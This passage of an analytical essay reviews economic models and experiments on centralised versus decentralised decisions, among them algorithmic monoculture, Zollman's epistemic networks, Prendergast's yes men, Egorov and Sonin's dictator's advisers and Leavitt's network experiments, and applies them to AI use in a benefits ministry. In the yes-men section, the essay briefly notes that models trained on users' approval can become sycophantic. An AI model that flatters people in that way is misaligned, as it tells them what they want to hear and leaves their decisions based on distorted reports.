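In the models so far, the designer chooses the structure. In a distributed network, each office may choose its own tools, and a choice that makes sense for each office can be bad for all of them together. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that err alike. They show that harm can occur even without a shock like the one in the usual warning from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every field has the same variety.

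In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms but unknown to them. A firm can have its own human evaluator rank the candidates, or it can buy an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

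Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. A human evaluator ranks the best one first 57.1 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5 percent of the time. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each firm's hire then has the following expected value, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

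| | Rival uses a human evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses a human evaluator** | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 1.272 | 1.233 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up with 1.233 when they could have had 1.241. The loss occurs because the firm that hires second takes the next name on the same list, which may rank the best candidate too low. A separate evaluator would assess the remaining candidates afresh and would sometimes find someone the other firm had missed.

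The theorem depends on two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be better on average than the runner-up on the same list, which makes a fresh ranking better than going further down an old one. Second, a firm must do better when it hires after a less accurate rival, because such a rival leaves better candidates behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though it leaves both worse off.

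Kleinberg and Raghavan do not prove this for every more accurate algorithm. In the example, a slightly better algorithm would raise quality even though both firms used it. The two conditions always hold in the Mallows model, and they hold for three candidates when errors follow a bell curve, but they do not hold in every case. In Plackett–Luce, another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

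The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are modest. In one case with three candidates, total value falls by about 4 percent. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 when it could have had 0.552. They leave open how large the loss could become, and observe that if some hires do more harm than good, monoculture can turn a positive total into a negative one.

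Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, when no hire has a negative value, firms that choose their own advisers always achieve at least half the total value of the best possible choice of advisers. This holds for any number of firms and algorithms. (A different Kleinberg, Jon, co-wrote the earlier paper.)

Their proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best possible ones. Some of the people a firm would hire under the best choices may, under the actual choices, have been hired earlier by other firms. If those people account for at least half the value of the best possible hires, the actual total includes at least that half. Otherwise, more than half of the value lies in people who were still available when each firm's turn came. A firm could then have hired someone at least as good, on average, by switching to the adviser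 it would use under the best choices. Since no firm in equilibrium gains by switching, the firms' actual hires must already be worth at least half as much as the best possible ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture "is not that bad", which is generous given that their guarantee permits the loss of half the value, although the known examples lose much less. The guarantee also assumes that an adviser is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. If advice is systematically biased, for example against people from one region, the guarantee weakens as the bias grows and disappears if the bias is unlimited. A ministry has most reason to worry about systematic bias, because it does not average out.

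Monoculture affects who bears the errors as well as average quality. Consider two town offices that each approve 80 percent of good applicants. If they judge independently, both refuse 4 percent of good applicants, and another 32 percent get one refusal and one approval. If they share a model, both refuse the same 20 percent. Each office makes as many mistakes in either case, but with a shared model, a refused applicant gains nothing by applying to the other office. Researchers call this outcome homogenization, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Bommasani and colleagues with introducing a way to measure it.

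Even so, sharing a model need not shut more people out. If the shared model approved 96 percent of good applicants, both offices would refuse only 4 percent of them, the same as two independent offices. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of such exclusion. But they conclude that several algorithms provide better information than one if the single algorithm is only as good as each of the others. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem, so even one of the people who first made the case against monoculture now qualifies it.

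*Monoculture Robust Learning* describes research on "model multiplicity", which found that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give different results for particular people. A ministry may therefore be able to give its tribunal a different model from its caseworkers' without losing accuracy, though it would have to check that the two models make errors on different claims.

Events after the first round of decisions also matter. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which AI agents choose carriers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. On the first day the agents agree extremely closely, as the theory of monoculture predicts. Whether the effect lasts depends on the market's institutions, not on which models the agents use. In a real market, a carrier that everyone ignores might cut its prices to attract attention again,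 but a family that every office refuses has nothing similar to offer.

### When more communication leads a group astray

The models of review treat reviewers as judges who never learn. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman instead modeled scientists who learn from one another's results. He found that a community of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' experiments. His simulations also showed a trade-off between reliability and speed.

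*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with an example about doctors. An old drug works half the time. A new drug works slightly more often, but the doctors don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, and prescribes whichever drug she thinks is better. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she communicates with, then updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

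A doctor who gives up on the new drug stops producing evidence about it. If every doctor gives up, nobody can discover the mistake. When all doctors share their results with each other, an unlucky series of patients can discourage everyone at once. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, only a few see the unlucky results. Others keep prescribing the new drug, and their better results eventually spread around the ring.

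Writers on this effect often use the history of stomach ulcers as an example. A bacterium causes most ulcers, but researchers dropped that hypothesis in the mid-twentieth century. On the usual account, they did so mainly because a large study by a prominent gastroenterologist found no bacteria in the stomach. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) treats this account as a claim to be tested, so the case is better used to illustrate the effect than as evidence for it.

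Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings, running each at least 10,000 times. In the original, the old drug worked with probability 0.5 and the new one with 0.501, a difference that would be hard to detect in any hospital. With ten doctors who each treated 1,000 patients a round, raising the new drug's success rate to 0.51 reduced the ring's advantage over the fully connected group to less than 2 percentage points. At 0.525 the advantage disappeared. It also shrank as the community grew. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the ring found the better drug in 100 percent of runs and the fully connected group in 99.12 percent. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

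They conclude that less communication helps only when learning is difficult, that is, when there are few researchers, small batches of data and nearly equal options. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) reports a similar result from simulations. A few groups settled on the wrong answer, but only on harder problems and only when everyone was connected to everyone else.

Other assumptions can reverse the result. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a version by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which doctors sometimes try the drug they believe to be worse. If they do this often enough, the connected group does better than the ring. Rosenstock and colleagues also describe a model by Holman and Bruner in which some members simply try to win the others over to their view. The connected group does better in that model too.

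In their reply, Rosenstock and colleagues seem right about the remedy, since it would be strange to withhold data from people when they have too little of it. They suggest keeping some stubborn or curious members who go on testing the unpopular option, or requiring more evidence before anyone abandons it. Wu and O'Connor (2021) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that measures like these, which keep a variety of approaches alive, can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

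A benefits ministry can easily end up in the doctors' situation. Suppose a program wrongly learns from a few early frauds that claims from seasonal workers are suspect. If the ministry then refuses all such claims without investigation, it collects no evidence that most of them were honest. If every town office uses the same program, no office will collect that evidence. The ministry can avoid this by fully investigating a random sample of the claims it would otherwise refuse, which serves the same purpose as the curious doctor and lets the offices keep sharing their data.

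### Fear, lies and the power to punish

Sah and Stiglitz's reviewers and Zollman's doctors honestly report what they judged or saw, but some later models add social pressure. Mohseni and Williams (2019) study people who tend to conform to the opinions of those they are connected to. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a model in which people share opinions but not the evidence behind them. Their stated opinions are especially uninformative when everyone is linked to one central person. A ring works better, because people with fewer connections are more likely to say what they think. This disadvantage of centralisation does not depend on how much information the centre can process.

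Fear is a much stronger pressure than conformity. The officials across China who overstated harvests in the Great Leap Forward all had reason to fear the same leadership. This can be described as a high correlation between reviewers, but the formula would miss that fear also changes how often each reviewer approves. Suppose a reviewer who normally approves 30 percent of bad proposals approves 90 percent of those the minister is known to favour. Two such reviewers in a hierarchy pass 81 percent of the minister's bad proposals, even if their remaining errors are independent. Giving them different AI models won't help if both have to answer to the minister for disagreeing.

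The models also assume that everyone follows the rules. In Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, one reviewer's objection is enough to stop a proposal, but Peng Dehuai's objection at Lushan did not stop the Great Leap Forward. A model of Mao's government would need someone who can ignore a vote, punish the voter or change the number of votes required. It would also need to include what people gain or lose by reporting honestly, which these models leave out.

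In the discussion paper *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz examine who appoints the decision-makers and find that the quality of managers varies more over time in a centralised system. A very able leader who appoints everyone improves the whole system, and a poor one presumably does damage just as widely. The poor leader in such a model is only a bad judge of managers, but a leader who judges managers well could do the same damage by preferring obedient ones to able ones.

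## Formal models of who decides and who tells the truth

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers hold fixed posts and report what they think. Economists have built other models to cover what this leaves out. Some cover who should control a shop, factory or office, depending on who has the knowledge about it. Others cover what an adviser gains or loses by telling the truth to the person in control. The claim that AI makes central control workable rests mainly on a model of the first kind, which assumes truthful reporting.

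### Local knowledge and the right to decide

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge into a model with two local managers and a headquarters. In one of their examples, a café franchise, either the manager or headquarters can own each café and its ovens. Ownership matters because contracts can't cover everything, such as how thoroughly a manager should learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat. She will therefore put in only the effort she expects to profit from.

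How much a manager gains from her effort depends on her bargaining position. Once the business has earned its money, the parties divide it by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each party receives the average of what it adds when it joins the business, taken over every order in which the parties could join. A manager joins last in a third of the orders, and her effort then adds to the whole business. In a sixth of them, only headquarters has joined before her. In the other half, headquarters has not joined yet, and her effort adds only what she can earn alone, because the managers can cooperate only through headquarters. She can earn something alone if she owns her café, but not if she owns nothing.

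Which arrangement is better then depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor that multiplies the yield of a manager's extra effort when headquarters directs both cafés together, so a λ of 1 means no gain. Local autonomy, α, is the share of what her effort yields with headquarters that she could also get without it, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

If headquarters owns both cafés, the sixth of the orders in which she joins headquarters counts λ times as much. If she owns her own café, that sixth counts once, but the half in which she is alone adds α/2. The remaining third is the same either way. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

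λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters' own incentive to invest is at least as strong when it owns everything, so this condition guarantees that centralisation yields more in total. The condition requires coordination to make effort more than 1.6 times as productive if α is 0.2, and more than 2.5 times if α is 0.5. Centralisation can also yield more with a smaller λ if headquarters' investments matter much more than the managers'.

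Hayek's objection applies when a café is worthless without knowledge of its neighbourhood and only its manager can hold that knowledge. Headquarters may own both cafés, but with only one manager on its side, it can run only one. Headquarters and that manager then have no coordination gain to bargain over, while the managers still lose what they could have earned alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that in this case total output is always higher when the managers own their cafés.

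They argue that AI removes this obstacle by making local knowledge transferable. Software can digitise old records, pick up know-how from transcripts or eye-tracking of skilled workers, and find patterns, for example in fraud, that no person could list. Headquarters can then own the knowledge along with the ovens. Even in this model, though, AI does not make centralisation better by itself, because λ must still be large enough.

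The café example only partly fits a government office. In the benefits ministry, λ would reflect gains such as noticing that two towns are paying the same claimant, and α would reflect how well a town office could manage without headquarters. But a town office can't leave the ministry and keep the proceeds. The parties in the model also choose the ownership arrangement together, whereas a minister or a ruler can impose one. And the model ranks arrangements by total output and does not account for whether a refused claimant can contest the decision.

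Centralising decisions can also weaken the incentive to gather local knowledge. A program can copy what the caseworker in the fishing town knows about this year's season, but she has less reason to find out about next year's if headquarters decides every case. This problem does not arise when λ exceeds 1 + 3α, because central ownership then strengthens the managers' incentives. When centralisation is the better arrangement at a smaller λ, managers may still learn less under it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise a related worry in their conclusion, that people with less control may invest less in their own skills.

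### How much the centre can handle

Headquarters may own all the knowledge and still be unable to use it. In a larger version of the model there are N cafés, and headquarters can process only K of them in each round of decisions. If all the cafés are alike, centralisation is certain to be better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

The fraction N/K is large when headquarters can attend to only a few of its cafés. The fraction (N + 1)/(N − 1) comes from the Shapley value, whose weights change with the number of parties. With two cafés and room for both, the formula reduces to 1 + 3α. For ten cafés it gives these thresholds:

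| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | λ must exceed, if α = 0.2 | λ must exceed, if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 6.22 | 8.06 |
| **5** | 2.49 | 3.22 |
| **8** | 1.56 | 2.01 |
| **10** | 1.24 | 1.61 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI raises K because models can take in hundreds of pages at once, work faster than before and search very large databases. If α is 0.2, increasing the number of cafés a centre handles from five to all ten halves the threshold.

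Much of that fall comes from the harsh assumption that a café that headquarters owns but cannot process adds nothing to this part of the manager's incentive, as if it had shut. If the café kept running at its ordinary, uncoordinated yield, the threshold at K = 5 would be only about 1.49, and raising K to 10 would matter far less. Even with very many cafés and enough capacity to process them all, λ still has to exceed roughly 1 + α.

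Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons some decisions might stay local. Models trained on past data handle common cases well and rare ones badly, and in a ministry the rare cases would be the claimants with the most unusual lives. Local people may also react better in turbulent times. Laws can keep a human in charge or forbid pooling data, even when that is less efficient. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to affect a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, but the legal limits depend on what legislatures want.

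### What firms have done so far

Their most direct evidence comes from shops. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a program at headquarters to set when each store mixed dough, what it baked and when it handed out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central category managers came to decide what each store would stock and how much. Both firms plainly centralised decisions, using software much cruder than today's.

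Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to rising market concentration. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 percent now. Across the private sector, the share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown more, with larger gains in sales than in staff.

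This is weaker support, because a firm can grow while giving its managers more freedom, and mergers and cheap imports also favour large firms. Most of the rise came before the current generation of AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave open whether firms that adopt AI go on to centralise their decisions, which would be the most important test of their argument.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise firms but argues that it could equally decentralise them. Staff at headquarters hold much tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while a franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge transferable too, a restaurant owner can forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in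 an innovation challenge.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge can flow outward, but think large coordination gains would still favour centralisation. In their terms, though, Goldfarb's restaurant owner has a higher α. If AI raised α from 0.2 to 0.6 in the chain of ten cafés, the threshold at full capacity would rise from 1.24 to 1.73. The same technology can therefore make centralisation possible but less worthwhile, and we can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

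Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, as the internet did, and notes that 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. But using a model does not mean controlling it. In his example of online platforms, millions of small sellers make their own business decisions with sophisticated shared tools, but the platform's owner still sets the fees and can suspend a seller. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig observe that any hub can withhold the whole network, while a single member can withhold only her own assets. Goldfarb also acknowledges that decentralisation would put tools for cyberattacks and misinformation into more hands.

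Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted billion-dollar companies with one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see this as a sign of centralisation, because so few people would control so much, while Goldfarb sees it as possible evidence of radical decentralisation, because one person could compete with a corporation. Both descriptions would be accurate, but the number of such companies and who supplied their AI would matter more for the present question.

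*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) helps to explain why technology can either centralise or decentralise decisions. It starts from management by exception, in which staff settle the problems they can and pass the harder ones up. Software that gives a plant manager better information lets her settle more problems herself, while easier communication with headquarters leads her to pass more of them up. Data on American and European manufacturers fitted this model. Plant managers had more autonomy where firms used planning software, and workers had more where firms used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both had less where the firm had an intranet.

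AI belongs to both categories. A program that answers a caseworker's questions about benefit law resembles the planning software, while one that reads her case notes and sends the minister a summary resembles the intranet. A ministry could run both on the same model, so knowing that it has adopted AI is not enough to predict who will make decisions.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) add AI to a model of management by exception. In their model, AI that only advises benefits the least knowledgeable people most, because it helps them with hard problems and doesn't compete for their jobs. AI that can also work on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, but total output is higher. They study pay and output, not authority. Still, their result suggests that an institution that cares only about output will tend to choose autonomous AI, even where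 advisory AI would help its junior staff more.

### Yes men

In all these models, knowledge either reaches the centre unaltered or stays where it is. But a caseworker may write different notes if she knows that headquarters will read them and judge her by them.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this can happen in an ordinary firm where nobody threatens anyone. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* outlines the mechanism. A boss has a rough estimate of some number, such as the share of benefit claims that are fraudulent, and wants an employee to investigate it properly. If he never learns the true figure, he can't pay her for being right. The best he can do is reward her when her answer is close to his own estimate.

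If her reward shrinks with the square of the gap between the two figures, she does best to report her best guess of what the minister thinks. This does no harm if she knows nothing about his opinion, because his estimate also tracks the truth and her honest finding is the best guess she has. But suppose her files point to a fraud rate of 2 percent, and colleagues tell her that the minister believes it is 10. If she gives the rumour three times the weight of her own evidence, she reports 8 percent. The minister will probably feel confirmed in his view, and he can't tell how much of the 8 percent is evidence.

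Prendergast found that a firm may do better to drop performance pay altogether, because honest reports from employees who try less hard can be worth more than the work of diligent employees who tell the boss what he wants to hear. He also found that conformity is likely to make decisions more centralised, presumably because a boss whose employees mostly repeat his own views might as well rely on his own judgment. On this account, a centre may take over decisions even though it has learned nothing new from its subordinates.

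How general the result is remains open to dispute. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. That is reassuring where firms can write such a contract and employees can enforce it, but less so for an official under a ruler who can break any promise. An essay on Overcoming Bias points out that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide his opinion until the report is in, yet real bosses surrounded by yes men usually make their opinions plain. The essay suggests they do this because their own bosses will think less of them if their staff disagree with them. If so, better pay for honest reports won't help much, because the boss does not want them.

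AI could break this chain by providing an independent measure of the truth. If a program could reliably establish the facts in a random sample of claims, the ministry could pay the caseworker for matching those facts. But the answers to many questions ministers ask can't be checked this way. For example, nobody can later look up what would have happened under a policy the government rejected.

AI could also make it easier for employees to match their reports to a superior's opinion. If everyone knows that the minister forms his opinion by consulting a particular model, each employee can ask the same model first and hand in its answer. Anyone with access to the model could then learn the minister's opinion, which Prendergast's employee had to piece together from rumours. Replacing the employee with a model would not fully solve the problem, because developers who train models on users' approval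 reward agreement much as Prendergast's boss does, and the resulting models can be sycophantic.

### Rulers who choose worse advice

In Prendergast's model, the boss wants the truth but fails to get it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes a ruler who knowingly appoints advisers less able to find the truth. The theory covers disastrous decisions by dictators in general, including the Great Leap Forward.

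In each period the ruler may be vulnerable to a challenger, but he can't tell whether he is. He can take a costly precaution, and he loses power only if he is vulnerable and hasn't taken it. To find out whether he is vulnerable, he appoints an adviser, whose competence θ is the probability that the adviser reads the situation correctly. θ ranges from 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, to 1.

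An adviser who sees danger can report it and collect his wage. He can also tell the ruler that all is well, in the hope of a reward from the challenger. The risk is that he has misjudged. If the ruler was safe after all, he survives, discovers the lie and punishes it. The adviser therefore betrays him only if the challenger's reward exceeds

w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ)/(qθ),

where w is the wage, π is the punishment and q is the probability that the ruler is vulnerable. As θ rises, the last fraction shrinks. A mediocre adviser is never sure enough of the danger to bet on it. An adviser who is always right will switch sides for anything better than his wage.

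To illustrate the effect on the ruler's choice with invented numbers, let q be 0.3, the wage 1 and the punishment 9. The rewards on offer average 2.5 and follow an exponential distribution, so large ones are rarer than small ones.

| | Adviser right 80% of the time | Adviser right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward needed to turn him** | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| **Ruler falls through an honest mistake** | 6.0% | 3.0% |
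| **Ruler falls through betrayal** | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| **Ruler takes the costly precaution** | 35.5% | 25.9% |

The abler adviser makes half as many honest mistakes and saves the ruler many needless precautions, but he is the more dangerous man to employ. Which of the two the ruler prefers depends on how much he has to lose. If falling from power would cost him four times as much as the precaution does, he should take the abler adviser. If it would cost him seven times as much, he should take the other. (Beyond about eight and a half times, he should ignore them both and always take the precaution.)

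Repression raises those stakes. The winner of each struggle for power decides whether to execute the loser. Execution prevents the loser from returning and may delay the next challenge. But it also gives the ruler a reputation for killing rivals, so whoever overthrows him will not dare to let him live. With more to lose, he appoints advisers who are more loyal but less able, and they lead him into more mistakes, which make his fall more likely. Since he can't undo his reputation, he also has no reason to spare the next rival.

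Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023) quotes Egorov's conclusion that in autocracies "things tend to go downhill". The formal result is less pessimistic. A repressive equilibrium always exists, because a leader who expects to be killed after losing power has no reason to spare defeated rivals, but under some conditions there is also a stable equilibrium in which winners spare losers, face little risk themselves and can safely appoint able advisers. Egorov and Sonin note that 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held the post more than once, which they could hardly have done if each winner had killed his predecessor. According to Kellogg Insight, Egorov also thinks that a regular change of leader, as in China before Xi Jinping, resets the process of decline.

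The theory fits the case in its title only indirectly, because nobody supposes that Vladimir Putin's advisers misled him about Ukraine on behalf of the opposition. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that the disasters they list did not come from treason. They argue that a ruler who picks weak advisers to protect himself from treason gets weak advice on everything else too. That is plausible, but their model doesn't include it. They also mention the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a damaging misjudgment by a democracy, so the mechanism can't be the only source of such errors.

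In a version of the model with two advisers, each is warier of betraying the ruler because a plot needs them both. The ruler can therefore risk appointing abler people, but he still prefers less able ones as the stakes rise.

Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, models how advisers' lies to a ruler develop over time. If the harvest is 10 tons short of the plan and the advisers admit to only 4, the ruler corrects for 4, so the true shortfall persists and may grow. An adviser who then wanted to be honest would have to report that the shortfall had jumped from 4 tons to 10, and either explain the jump or confess. For this reason, Putkaradze assumes for most of the paper that deception never decreases. In the model, control works well for a few months to a year, and then the country slowly declines while the ruler believes he is doing reasonably well. This result follows partly from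 the assumption, but the reason for the assumption is a good one and applies to any official who inherits false figures.

### What an AI adviser would change

The opposition cannot win over a program with a reward. If the ruler in the example could replace his adviser with a program that was right 90 percent of the time and reported everything it found, his chance of falling when challenged would be 3 percent, compared with 7.6 percent with the loyal but mediocre adviser. He would no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence. Such a regime would make fewer mistakes and be harder to remove.

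The regime might also become more repressive. In the equilibrium where winners spare losers, winners hold back because they might later be defeated themselves. A ruler whose program was never wrong would not expect to be defeated, so a reputation for killing would not put him at risk, while killing rivals would still let him take fewer precautions. This follows from Egorov and Sonin's equations, though they do not discuss AI. It assumes that challengers gain nothing comparable from their own AI.

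A ruler who replaces an adviser with a program may still be betrayed by the people who run it. Someone has to supply the program, maintain it and decide what data it receives, and the opposition can try to bribe that person. An engineer who knows the system well enough to keep it accurate can also corrupt it, so the ruler may prefer a loyal engineer to a good one, for the same reason that he preferred a mediocre adviser. Independent systems from several suppliers would help, as a second adviser does, as long as no one person could tamper with them all.

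The program also needs a source of information about the danger. Sensors that measured the harvest directly would let the ruler start again from accurate figures, though the officials who had hidden the shortfall would have strong reason to obstruct them. Sensors could not measure his generals' loyalty, and surveillance would give the generals another reason to hide their opinions.

In Egorov and Sonin's model, the stakes for a ruler depend on what happens to him after he loses power, which AI would not change. A minister in a democracy who loses an election can expect to keep her pension and perhaps stand again. By their reasoning, she can therefore risk having officials who know enough to bring her down.

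## Experiments on people and AI models in networks

Formal models rely on assumptions about what people do with the information they receive. Researchers can observe this directly in experiments, by randomly assigning volunteers to different networks, giving them all the same problem and counting their mistakes. Psychologists have run such experiments on people since the 1940s, and computer scientists now run them on AI models. The human volunteers have little to gain by lying, so the results mainly concern overload, honest error and unequal influence.

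### Small groups passing notes

Leavitt (1949; published as an article in 1951), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, seated groups of five Massachusetts Institute of Technology students around a table divided by partitions. Each student had a card with five symbols, only one of which appeared on all five cards. To find the shared symbol, the students passed written notes through slots, and Leavitt varied which slots were open to create four patterns. In the wheel, four students could write only to a fifth at the centre. In the circle, each could write to two neighbours. The chain was a line of five, and the Y was a line with a fork at one end. Five groups worked in each pattern, and each solved 15 problems.

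| Average per group | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fastest correct solution (seconds)** | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| **Fewest notes in a correct solution** | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| **Errors** | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| **Errors never corrected** | 6.4 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| **Enjoyment of the job (0 to 100)** | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

The wheel groups usually settled into a routine by the fourth or fifth problem, in which everyone wrote to the student at the centre, who worked out the answer and sent it back. The circle groups never found a stable routine and made the most errors.

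The average for the wheel groups is misleading because one group made 34 of their 49 errors. Its central student mistook the notes he received for answers and passed them on, so the whole group shared his mistake. The group took several problems to recover. Over the last eight problems, the wheel groups averaged 0.6 errors, compared with 7.6 for the circle groups.

The circle groups corrected 61 percent of their errors, compared with 37 percent for the chain and 38 percent for the Y. Leavitt reported that the circle's share was the highest of any pattern, but by his own figures the wheel groups corrected 78 percent, mostly in the one confused group. He suggested that people at the edge of a network come to see themselves as subordinates and accept whatever answer they are given, while people with two sources can compare them. That is plausible, but five groups per pattern are too few to establish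 it, and he listed self-correction only among the differences that might exist.

The task was also easy, since one student could take in all five cards at a glance. Later experimenters, among them the psychologist Marvin Shaw, set harder problems and found that decentralised patterns usually did better. Shaw argued that the person at the centre becomes saturated with messages and work. A pilot study by Crino, White and Porfert in *Simulation*, which used a business simulation and office telephones, also found that the chain outperformed the wheel. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence* describes the trade-off. Centralisation almost guarantees that someone in the core of the network can see all the critical information, but the core can also become a bottleneck.

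AI could plausibly relieve the saturated centre, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, but it might not have helped Leavitt's confused student, who had plenty of capacity but misunderstood what he was reading.

### Forty people making estimates

Leavitt's problem had one answer that anyone with all the cards could verify. Institutions more often have to estimate something nobody can check until later, such as next year's claims. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) studied this kind of task with 1,360 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture and guessed, for example, how many sweets were in a jar or how many calories were in a meal. Twice, they saw the average guess of the people they were connected to and revised their own. They earned more money if their final guess was accurate.

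The experiment had 13 decentralised networks, in which everyone had the same number of connections, and 13 centralised ones, in which one person had far more than the rest. Each network had 40 members. Another 320 people revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's.

In the decentralised networks, the spread of guesses fell by 43 percent. The average person's error also fell, by 23 percent, while the error of the group's median guess fell by 12 percent and that of its mean by 10 percent. Many theorists had expected the loss of diversity to make a crowd less accurate. People whose first guesses were good changed them less than people whose first guesses were bad, so the good guesses kept influencing the others.

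In the centralised networks, the group's accuracy depended on the person in the middle. Suppose a jar holds 1,000 sweets and the group's average guess is 800. A central person who guesses 1,100 pulls the group towards the truth, and one who guesses 600 pulls it further away. The centralised groups were as likely to get worse as to get better.

Some evidence suggests that structured exchange also helps in professional work. In *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,941 practising clinicians for 84 group trials on seven clinical cases. They found that structured networks reduced mistakes in diagnosis and treatment.

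Decentralised networks do not always estimate better than centralised ones. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments, including the one by Becker and colleagues, with 2,885 participants in total. They found that centralised influence helped when the first guesses included a few wild overestimates, and hurt when the guesses were spread more evenly.

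For example, suppose the true number is 1,000, nine people guess exactly that, and the tenth guesses 11,000. Their average is 2,000, an error of 1,000. Now suppose one randomly chosen person has a third of the influence and all ten share the rest equally. Nine times out of ten, that person guessed correctly, and the group's estimate improves to about 1,667. One time in ten, that person guessed 11,000, and the estimate rises to 5,000. The centralised group usually comes closer to the truth, but its average error is also 1,000 because its rare failures are so large. An institution that can survive many small mistakes but not one huge mistake should prefer the equal average.

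Almaatouq and colleagues measured the size of errors as well as how often groups improved, and in the experiments centralised influence did better on both measures when wild guesses were common. But they treated any conversation as more centralised than no conversation, because some people are more talkative or persuasive. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) applies the same idea to informal discussion. The result from Almaatouq and colleagues is therefore partly about whether people should talk at all, and is weaker evidence on whether one office should decide.

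### When the centre holds on to its own opinion

The person at the centre may also have all the information and fail to use it. *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2025) demonstrated this with networks of 18 people. A computer secretly chose white or blue, and each participant received a private hint that was right 70 percent of the time. They all guessed the colour, saw the guesses of the people they were connected to, and guessed again until everyone stopped changing their minds. One randomly selected guess paid $20 if right and $5 if wrong.

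If the participants could pool all 18 hints, the majority would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time. A network with one person connected to everybody should reach the majority's answer in three rounds, barring a tie. Everyone first guesses according to their own hint, so the central person sees all the hints. She then switches to the majority's colour, and the others copy her.

In practice, these networks often failed even when a large majority of the hints were right. Central people tended to stick with their own hint when it differed from the majority. The others copied the central person less than they should have, apparently because they didn't trust that person to have followed the evidence. They copied more when they saw the central person change their mind.

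Agranov and colleagues then changed one of the networks so that the central person received no hint, and told everyone about the change. This removed over 70 percent of the errors that central people had made when their own hint was in the minority. Participants who disagreed with the central person also became more willing to copy them.

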